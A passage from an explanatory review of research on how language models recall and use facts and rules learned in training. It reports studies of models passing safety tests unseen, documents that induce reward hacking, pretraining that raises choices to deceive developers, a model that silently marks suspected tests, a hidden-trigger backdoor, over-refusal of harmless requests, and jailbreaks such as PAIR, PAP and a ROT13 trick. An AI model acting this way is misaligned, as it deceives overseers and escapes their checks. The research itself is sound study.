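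Gekhman and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the extra text. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts stated in each chain of thought, and removed any that merely repeated the question. They also removed the answer, because otherwise the test would only show that a model can copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in two passes over each list, first deleting statements that gave the correct answer and then those that gave the tested model's answer, which could be different.

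This filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in another context, so the right name could still be on the list. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter filter that deleted every fact containing the answer. The model did worse with these shorter lists, but still much better than with meaningless text of similar length.

They gave the list back to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways. Putting it in the prompt with reasoning off recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Using it in place of the model's reasoning worked better still, and on EntityQuestions this matched full reasoning with far less text. In both cases, replacing the facts with a meaningless sentence of about the same total length gave much lower scores.

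One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king from this reasoning and left the first nine kings. With reasoning off, the model answered correctly when given that list. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

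This example is arguably closer to reciting a memorized sequence, like the digits of pi, than to remembering a related fact. Few texts are likely to call Birendra the tenth king, but many list the kings in order, and after the first nine, the next name is the answer. Similarly, the biography models often could not give a birth year until they had written the month and day that came before it in training. In other cases, what the model writes first is less closely linked to the answer, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from reciting sequences.

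The text that helps a model recall a fact need not contain that fact. The first nine kings are in the context when the model names the tenth, but the tenth name still has to come from the weights. So writing can help a model retrieve a fact, as well as pass a retrieved fact to the next step.

### Invented facts along the way

Some of the facts a model writes while thinking may be wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from every chain of thought. They discarded chains of thought that contained no facts or that had facts Gemini couldn't classify as correct or incorrect. They divided the rest into those with only correct facts and those with at least one invented fact. They also checked 20 of Gemini's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.

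Chains of thought with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 26.4% for those with an invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain some of this, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought for the same question, using questions with at least ten chains containing invented facts and ten containing only correct ones. They plotted the share of right answers after invented facts against the share after correct facts and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so invented facts went with wrong answers even within a question, though the difference was much smaller than in the overall percentages.

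Even that difference may be overstated. With as few as ten chains of thought on one side, the shares are uncertain, and random error in the horizontal-axis values tends to flatten a fitted line. The comparison also doesn't prove that the invented fact caused the wrong answer. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would test that more directly.

The researchers estimated how much accuracy a system could gain by choosing among the chains of thought. On SimpleQA Verified, keeping only those that recalled some facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. The selection needs a search engine to check the facts, and a system that has one could look up the answer instead. The result matters more for training.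 *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, suggests rewarding models for factually correct reasoning steps.

Without a search engine, it is difficult to choose the right answer from several that a model has given. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal numbers, just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. The classifier was good at identifying which questions the model could answer, but much worse at identifying which of several answers to one question was right. Picking the answer it rated highest worked about as well as taking the most common answer.

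### When more thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues let their six models decline to answer, or in a few cases just asked for an answer. This table shows the share of 800 SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The models declined the rest.

| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
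| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

Reasoning did not improve the accuracy of the small Qwen3 models, while Qwen3-32B gained a great deal from it in Gekhman and colleagues' test. The larger model has probably stored more of the facts. The tests also measure different things, since a correct answer that turns up once in 100 attempts raises pass@100 but hardly affects accuracy on one attempt. Reasoning did make the small models decline many questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

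Once reasoning is on, making it longer adds little. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found no steady rise in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Several models gave more wrong answers with longer reasoning, mostly because they attempted questions they had declined with shorter reasoning. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA came from such questions.

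Its longer chains of thought show how this can happen. Asked about an award, the model first guessed that it "maybe" dated from 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort, where the rest of the reasoning often repeated it.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical limit. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the weights hold I bits of information about which one is right. However long the model thinks, its chance of being right is at most

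(I + 1) / log₂ m.

With 1,000 possible answers, a model with no information about the answer can't be right more than about 10% of the time, and one with 3 bits can't be right more than about 40% of the time. The bound is loose, since random guessing among 1,000 answers succeeds only 0.1% of the time. The bound allows a model to recover a stored fact by reasoning, because the information is already in the weights, but it rules out using longer reasoning to make up for a fact the model never learned.

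### Training models to recall

Models learn to reason mostly from mathematics and programming tasks, which may not teach them how to search their own memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by adding the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four reasoning models. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average. On mathematics problems, the same words slightly lowered the scores of three models, though GPT-5.2 improved there too. The gain in recall is small, but it means the models' usual reasoning was not their best for recalling facts.

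Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions from TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was right, and nothing rewarded good reasoning. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was small enough to be chance. Training the model instead to imitate its own successful chains of thought raised TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%.

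The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but it didn't look better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model reasoned its way to a wrong name. The trained model's reasoning was only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling", and it gave that answer. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the best reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the fact, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

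In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out useful facts. The model received a question and up to ten related facts that left out the answer, then added facts of its own. A second model, which did not change during training, answered from the combined list, and the first model earned a reward when that answer was right. In a second stage, the first model learned to answer with its own chain of thought. Training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on multi-step questions raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, which mostly needs single facts, from 51.6% to 59.5%. But Sun and colleagues' recitation prompt, which needs no training, reached 57.4% on TriviaQA and did better than the trained model on Natural Questions.

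Training can also improve recall when the model writes no reasoning before it answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer immediately, and tested them only on facts that did not appear in the training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model on Natural Questions, it rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Prompting the untrained models to reason step by step helped less, and sometimes not at all.

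The pass@k scores before and after this training were nearly equal at k = 256. The untrained models could already produce most of the answers, but so rarely that a user asking once would not have seen them. The trained models also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the untrained ones had failed in all 128 attempts. A model that misses an answer in 100 attempts without reasoning may therefore still be able to produce it that way, which weakens the strongest reading of Gekhman and colleagues' result. Their gap at k = 100 shows that reasoning makes some facts far easier to retrieve, but not that those facts require it.

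Reinforcement learning without written reasoning did not help on SimpleQA, where these small models rarely gave a correct answer for the training to strengthen. Ma and Hewitt's training with written reasoning barely helped there either. Neither team trained the same model both ways, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gain on TriviaQA depended on the written reasoning.

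## Chatbots that act on descriptions read in training

In the experiments described so far, researchers asked a model for a fact or something that follows from one, so the question itself could prompt the model to look up the fact. Other researchers give the model an ordinary request, such as a question about the weather, and check whether its reply fits a description that it read only in training.

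### Pangolin answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and described what each one does. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka always replies that it is helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on these descriptions, without any examples of Pangolin writing German. They then told the models in a prompt that Pangolin had received the input "What's the weather like?" and left the reply blank. The prompt was in English and did not mention German, so the models had to get the rule from their weights.

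They were worried that a model could pass a safety test by using what it had read about the test in pretraining. If it can do so without writing anything down, its overseers may see no sign of how it passed.

Repeating the same description word for word did not work. After reading 300 identical copies of each description, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT write 300 different wordings of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Rewording only a tenth of the copies was enough to beat the model before fine-tuning. Models had also needed to read several wordings of the invented biographies before they could answer questions about them.

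Scores rose further when the training data included 50 examples each from three other chatbots behaving as described. The largest GPT-3 then averaged 37%. It always gave Quokka's sentence, gave the right opposite 70% of the time and the right calling code 60% of the time, and never answered in German as Pangolin. Quokka is a poor test because its sentence appears in the training text, so the model only has to recite it. Without Quokka, the average is about 25%.

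In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by Latent, an invented company. Some training documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, so the model had to combine two newly learned facts, as with the invented couples. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA had the best average score, 9%. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. Berglund and colleagues argue that this requires combining the two facts, but the score alone doesn't rule out that the models had simply become more likely to write German whenever the prompt named an unfamiliar assistant.

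Berglund and colleagues also tried prompting the models to recall the description first. The prompt copied the layout of the training examples, in which a chatbot writes down the rule it has to follow and then answers. Their default prompt left room only for the reply, and when they checked ten replies per task, no model had written out its description. This table shows average accuracy for the four sizes of GPT-3:

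| Prompt | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply at once | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Recall the description first | 14% | 18% | 20% | 42% |

Prompts that encouraged recall gave no significant advantage. The recall prompt may even have had an unfair advantage, because its layout was familiar from training. But it did not always make a model recall the description, so a model that reliably wrote out the right description might have scored higher.

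Increasing model size helped much more. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task almost perfectly when asked, so the larger models were mainly better at acting on the description. Part of that gain did not depend on memory, since small models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt.

A weak effect of this kind can still matter if training continues. The researchers took LLaMA models with 7 billion weights, some of which had read about Pangolin and some of which had read only about the other chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning to train both groups to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

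R = S + 10 × G,

where S, between 0 and 1, measures how positive the review is, and G is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The models that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus, and their reward leveled off at about 0.95. The others were writing German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their reward reached 9.16. In the earlier test, a LLaMA model of this size had replied in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time. The description had made German just likely enough for the training to find and strengthen it.

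GPT-3 (2020) and LLaMA-1 (2023) are far weaker than current models. Later researchers found much stronger effects in larger models, including effects from facts that no training document states.

### A fact that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues studied what they call inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many pieces of training data and then uses it in a different kind of task. In one experiment, the training data gave only the distances and compass directions between known cities and "City 50337", a label for Paris. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometers of Paris, because these would have given the location away, and added noise to the distances.

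The researchers hid five cities in this way and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each. Without a chain of thought, and with no distances in the prompt, the model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. When they asked what people eat there and offered dishes from neighboring countries as the other options, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. A model that had seen only pairs of numbers for a function like x + 14 could often write out its definition. It could also find the input from the output, although it had only been trained in the other direction. They suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model already knows from pretraining how to reverse such a function. Models were much worse at applying one new function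 to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6 points even though their training had included such combinations of other functions.

Treutlein and colleagues tested which of Evans's two routes the model had taken by putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt, without allowing a chain of thought. On every task, GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and 200 examples helped little more than 10. If a model can't work out the city from distances in its prompt, it probably can't do so by recalling distances from its weights, so the researchers think it had learned the city during fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven, though, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples.

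In one task, a model had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. This takes at least 122 flips, and each training document showed only a few. The models rarely gave the right answer outright, but the probabilities they assigned identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, but both remained unreliable, especially with more complicated functions.

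### Teaching a claim through invented documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning goes beyond the rewordings used for Pangolin by training a model on a large collection of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote news articles, academic papers and textbook passages set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

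They then gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the claim was not absurd, the model usually used the false version in its work. It also used the claims in estimates that were only indirectly related to them. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The variety of the documents mattered a lot, as it had with Pangolin.

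Slocum and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B six false claims, then prompted it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering questions about them. Its agreement with the claims hardly changed with the number of steps. The model therefore didn't need to write anything first to give the implanted answer, and thinking rarely led it to doubt the claim. But the questions were about the claims themselves, so the result shows less about using a fact than the oven task does. Slocum and colleagues did not report a comparison of the oven task with and without reasoning.

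Training documents that describe a model can also change how it behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained Anthropic models on documents set either in a world where Claude always does this or in one where it never does. The documents discussed the behavior without giving examples of it. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

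In these tests, the models could reason in writing before answering. After training on the first set of documents, they reasoned about maximizing their reward in 7.3% of cases, up from 0.5%, so written reasoning might have caused part of the effect. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the test of whether a model matches its political answers to the user's views, this time having the models answer immediately. The documents still changed the answers in the expected direction after some kinds of reinforcement learning, but had no effect after supervised training on ordinary conversations. So the effect can appear without written reasoning, depending on the later training.

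Larger effects appear when the documents are part of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions for an AI in a difficult situation. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, 45% of the time. Adding about 1% of text in which AIs behave badly raised the rate to 51%, and adding about 1% in which they behave well lowered it to 9%. The added text covered situations like those in the questions, so some of the improvement could come from memorized answers. But on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the text about good behavior still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the text about bad behavior made no difference.

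After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses the same questions but has the model reason before answering, so it can't show whether the documents would have an effect without that reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that such training generalizes inconsistently to behaviors the researchers could not demonstrate, and that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override it.

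Models can also learn a claim from documents and then fail to use it. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, call this a "saliency problem" in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Their models stated the implanted information when asked, but often didn't reason from it or act on it in a later task. Leaving ordinary web pages out of the training data and writing documents that resembled the task both helped. For a test in which the model has to rewrite a program, for instance, documents about rules for rewriting such programs worked better than general ones. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the training documents helped most, but it damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation. This is another example of the Knowing–Using Gap, and the fixes mostly make the training text more like the situation in which the model will need the fact.

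### A marker for suspected tests

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, taught Qwen3.5-27B a harmless behavior by fine-tuning it on about 164,000 synthetic documents. The documents described X100, an invented family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. The researchers told Qwen3.5-27B in the prompt that it was an X100 model.

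After reading the documents, the model could produce the sign in the right situations, but it also wrote at length about whether it was being tested and whether it should add the sign. Donnelly and colleagues had another model delete those passages from the chains of thought, then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions. They also trained it directly to include the sign in answers to test questions and leave it out of answers to ordinary users. The table shows how often the sign appeared after this second stage, and how often the model's reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question.

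| Questions | Sign in answer | Reasoning mentions a test question | Sign when told it is a test | Sign when told it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 17.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 11.0% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 1.5% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

On the exam questions, about four fifths of the answers contained the sign without any written remark that the question looked like a test. In all four sets, the model mentioned an intention to evaluate it in at most 1% of its chains of thought. These figures show that the rule can affect an answer when the model doesn't mention it in its chain of thought. They do not compare answers with and without a chain of thought, because the model was still reasoning in writing about the questions.

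It is less clear that this behavior comes from the documents. By the second stage, the model had practiced adding the sign to many test questions, and it may have learned to connect the sign with how such questions look. The last two columns suggest that it learned more than that, because one sentence about whether it was being tested changed its behavior on almost every kind of question. But the sign hardly ever appeared when the model worked as an agent using software tools, even when the prompt said it was being tested. The training had included few such tasks, if any.

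After reading the documents, the model recalled the rule in writing, and practice then made it follow the rule without writing it down. The biography models also needed much more practice to use a birth month silently than to use one they had written down.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A model might follow a description without looking it up. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this in some well-known cases. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They put the extra weights in a single layer, where their effect is easier to see.

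In one task, the model learned to always pick the safe option in a series of invented choices. No training text called it cautious, but it described itself that way when asked. Wang, Engels and colleagues measured what the extra weights added to the network's internal numbers at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost every pair of tokens, the added numbers pointed along the same line. The fine-tuning had done something close to

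h ← h + v,

where h is the list of internal numbers at a token and v is a fixed list, called a steering vector, that barely depends on the text. The logit lens translated v into words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages.

According to the researchers, the network already represented caution, because pretraining text is full of cautious and reckless people, and other parts of the network already used this representation. Training only had to find the right list of numbers and add it everywhere. This makes the model more likely both to choose cautiously and to describe itself as "cautious", so it doesn't need to retrieve the self-description to behave cautiously. As a check, the researchers trained a steering vector without the extra weights, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning or better. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025)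 similarly reports that a single vector reproduced the full trained behavior.

For the hidden cities and functions, Wang, Engels and colleagues instead added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, such as "City 50337". From that layer on, the vector makes the network treat the code name as the real city, so the model can use everything it already knows about the city, including its food. This may be how GPT-3.5 answered the food question without first retrieving the word "Paris". Shi's method for two-hop questions has a similar effect, because it trains a model to process a description of a thing the way it processes the thing's name.

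The learned vector pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the network's numbers for the real city and its numbers for the code name. Separate training runs also produced quite different vectors for the same function, so many different vectors can apparently produce the same behavior when added.

It isn't clear how far this explanation extends. In the fourth task, the researchers trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With either fine-tuning or a steering vector, the model learned to do this but did not report that it had a trigger. The researchers did not test Pangolin or synthetic documents. One fixed vector can't explain Pangolin, because the same model also has to give calling codes as Aardvark and opposites as Raccoon. The name must at least select the behavior, as the code name does for the cities.

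The links a model forms in training can also lead it to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that correct and incorrect inferences from newly taught facts come from the same mechanism. Suppose a model reads about several people who live in Lyon and speak French, and then learns that Marta lives in Lyon. It may reasonably infer that Marta speaks French. If those people also all happened to play the cello, it may infer in the same way that Marta plays the cello. Huang and colleagues found both kinds of inference in five large language models.

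They also explain it with a one-layer transformer, whose output depends on the product of two grids of weights. Training tends toward the simplest product, as in the proofs about identity bridges. A simple product reuses a link between two properties for every person who has the first one, whether or not the first property causes the second, so the model can learn the link from few examples. The model has no step that checks whether an inference makes sense. A network with a single grid in place of the two, trained on the same task, did not learn to make these inferences.

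### Using a fact or acquiring a tendency

A model with a steering vector for caution may have acquired a tendency rather than be using a fact, much as a person can become more careful after an accident without thinking of it each time. A model that uses the fact that Pangolin answers in German should write German when acting as Pangolin but give calling codes when acting as Aardvark, and its behavior should change if the fact changes. A model with only a tendency would be more likely to write German in general.

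Several results favor the second reading. After the reinforcement learning with film reviews, the LLaMA models also wrote German somewhat more often when the prompt named other chatbots, although nothing in those chatbots' descriptions called for it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to play a character can make it do so fluently while barely changing what it represents internally as true. But in models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of harmful answer, it found that the internal representation of truth had shifted well beyond the subject of the training.

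The experiments with false claims fit the first reading better. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F can use the number in a program, a recipe and a budget for replacing ovens, tasks that share little except the fact. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal numbers. These mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. Stricter classifiers could still pick out most of the implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones. The belief could also depend on the task. A model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

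The hidden cities are an intermediate case. The model has stored something specific about one name and can use it to answer many kinds of questions, which is much of what people mean by knowing a fact. But it may never look up the fact in a separate step and then use the result. If using a fact only requires that the stored information lead to the right behavior in new situations, the city experiments show the model doing this, as does Pangolin in the cases where the model succeeds. The city experiments don't show it if using a fact also requires a separate lookup.

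Whether a model's behavior still depends on the fact it read affects how easily someone can correct it. Donnelly and colleagues' model almost stopped using the section sign when the prompt said that nobody was testing it, but that prompt changed the situation and not the rule. A stricter test would tell the model that X100 models have stopped using the sign. If it kept adding the sign to exam questions, its behavior would no longer depend on the fact it had read, even if it could still recite that fact.

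## Stating a rule and following it

Donnelly and colleagues' model kept following a rule after it had stopped writing the rule down. A model can also write out the right rule and then give an answer that breaks it. Once a rule is in the context, every layer has access to it, so a failure after that point is not a failure to retrieve the rule from the weights.

Using a rule takes more steps than using a birth month. The model has to find the rule that covers the case, apply it, and base its answer on the result. It can recall the wrong rule, misapply the right one, or state the right one and then answer without using it.

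### Training a model to recall its policy

The strongest case for writing the rule out is deliberative alignment, a training method that Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI developed for the company's o-series reasoning models. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the method, attributes many failures to ordinary safety training, which requires models to answer instantly and to work out the company's policy from large numbers of labeled examples. Earlier methods use the written policy only to decide which answers to reward, so the model never reads it.

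Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. The researchers give it a request along with the part of the safety policy that covers that kind of request, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor results. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the first model on the requests, the chains of thought that refer to the policy, and the answers. Without the policy in the prompt, the model can reproduce those chains of thought only if it has stored the policy in its weights. Reinforcement learning follows, and the second model, still able to read the policy, supplies part of the reward. The method therefore directly trains the model to state stored information before answering, though that information is a policy rather than a fact.

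OpenAI's example is a request written in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography site and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, recognizes the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI found that its o1 models were better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training, and at answering harmless requests that merely sound harmful. But o1 differs from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recalling the policy. Guan and colleagues also removed parts of the training in turn and found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement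 learning then refined its reasoning. Those findings are about how the model learned, and they don't show whether it needs to write the policy out each time it answers.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly, using open models. They wrote a detailed policy covering twelve kinds of harm, put it in the prompt, and told the models to reason through the relevant rules and cite them before deciding. In another version, they replaced the detailed policy with a short general rule and some example cases. They also fine-tuned models on 500 examples made by OpenAI's recipe, and fine-tuned other copies to refuse the same requests without reasoning first.

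The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds. PAP adds a misleading justification to the request. Llama 3 8B is a chat model, and Deepthought-8B is a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning.

| Version | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
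| Detailed policy in the prompt | 78.3% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72.2% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| Trained to refuse at once | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Trained to reason from the policy | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Trained to reason from rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Putting the policy in the prompt helped the reasoning model but badly hurt the chat model. It also hurt the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, raising PAIR's success rate from 33.6% to 58.5%. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the smaller Llama works through the policy but misapplies it, judging a harmful request to be safe, and complies. They suggest that a long list of harms makes a model look for the harms on the list and overlook others. The list also made all three models less helpful with safe requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain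 how to "eliminate jobs at my company" because of the word "eliminate".

Copies trained to refuse at once resisted both jailbreaks better, in all four columns, than copies trained to recall the policy from their weights and reason from it. But they also refused harmless requests indiscriminately, while the models trained on the short rule and cases kept more of their helpfulness. So where reasoning helped, it helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

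These results are weak evidence against OpenAI's method, because Jin and colleagues used few examples, small models and, in this comparison, no reinforcement learning. When they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' own reasoning about a short rule and cases, the models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. *STAR-S* (2026) similarly reports that safety scores rose steadily over repeated rounds of training a model on its own reasoning about safety rules. Some unsafe behavior survives such training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model. A written policy seems to help a model that has had a lot of practice using one, much as the biography models needed practice with hints before a written birth month helped them.

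### A strategy described but not carried out

It can be hard to say whether a model broke a safety policy, because policies leave room for judgment, but a researcher can calculate the answer to an economic game. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) uses Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition. Two cafés in a seaside resort each choose a location and a price, and every tourist buys from the café with the lower total of price and walking cost. If the cost of walking grows with the square of the distance, the cafés do best far apart, although it is tempting to put both in the middle, near the customers.

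Singh asked GPT-4.1-mini (an ordinary chat model) and GPT-5-mini (which reasons before it answers) eight questions about such markets. Each model answered three wordings of each question under five different prompts, with three attempts at each combination, for 720 responses in all. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Singh regraded 180 of them by hand and gave the same score to 176.

On three of the questions, the model had to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from prices and sales. For these, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each response identified the right strategy and whether it carried that strategy out. Each row of the table covers 27 responses. The three-stage prompt had the model state its principles, derive predictions from them, and then decide.

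| Model and prompt | Right strategy described | Right strategy carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three stages | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, three stages | 25.9% | 25.9% |

Across all five prompts, GPT-4.1-mini carried out the right strategy in one of 135 responses. It never did so on the plain questions. In 19 of those 27 responses it described the wrong strategy, and in the other eight it described the right one but misapplied it. Singh attributes this to the model's inability to do the several steps of inference that lead from the principle to a price or a location.

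With the three-stage prompt, GPT-5-mini described and carried out the right strategy equally often, and Singh concludes that the prompt closed the gap completely. But correct execution rose only from five responses to seven, while correct descriptions fell from ten to seven, so more than half of the gap closed because the model described the strategy correctly less often.

The seven responses that described the right strategy may not be the same seven that carried it out. Singh's table gives a gap of 14.8%, or four responses, for this prompt, even though the two totals are equal. That figure would make sense if it counts responses that described the right strategy without carrying it out, and this reading fits all the other entries in the table. If so, four of the seven correct descriptions were not carried out, and the model carried out the right strategy about as often with a wrong description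 (four times) as with a correct one (three times).

Across all eight questions, each graded out of ten, the three-stage prompt raised GPT-5-mini's average by 0.31 points and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. Telling the models to commit to a framework before solving the problem raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by 0.21 and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Telling them to argue against their own conclusions lowered both averages, GPT-5-mini's more. Both are small models from one company, and the questions cover one area of economics.

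### Rules that break down on long inputs

A simpler rule removes the doubt about whether the model understood it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might be following the rule for "plus", or a rule that gives the same answers for those numbers and 5 for anything larger. No finite list of past sums can settle which. Barman and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score can't show whether a model has learned a rule, and that researchers should keep the rule fixed and make the inputs longer.

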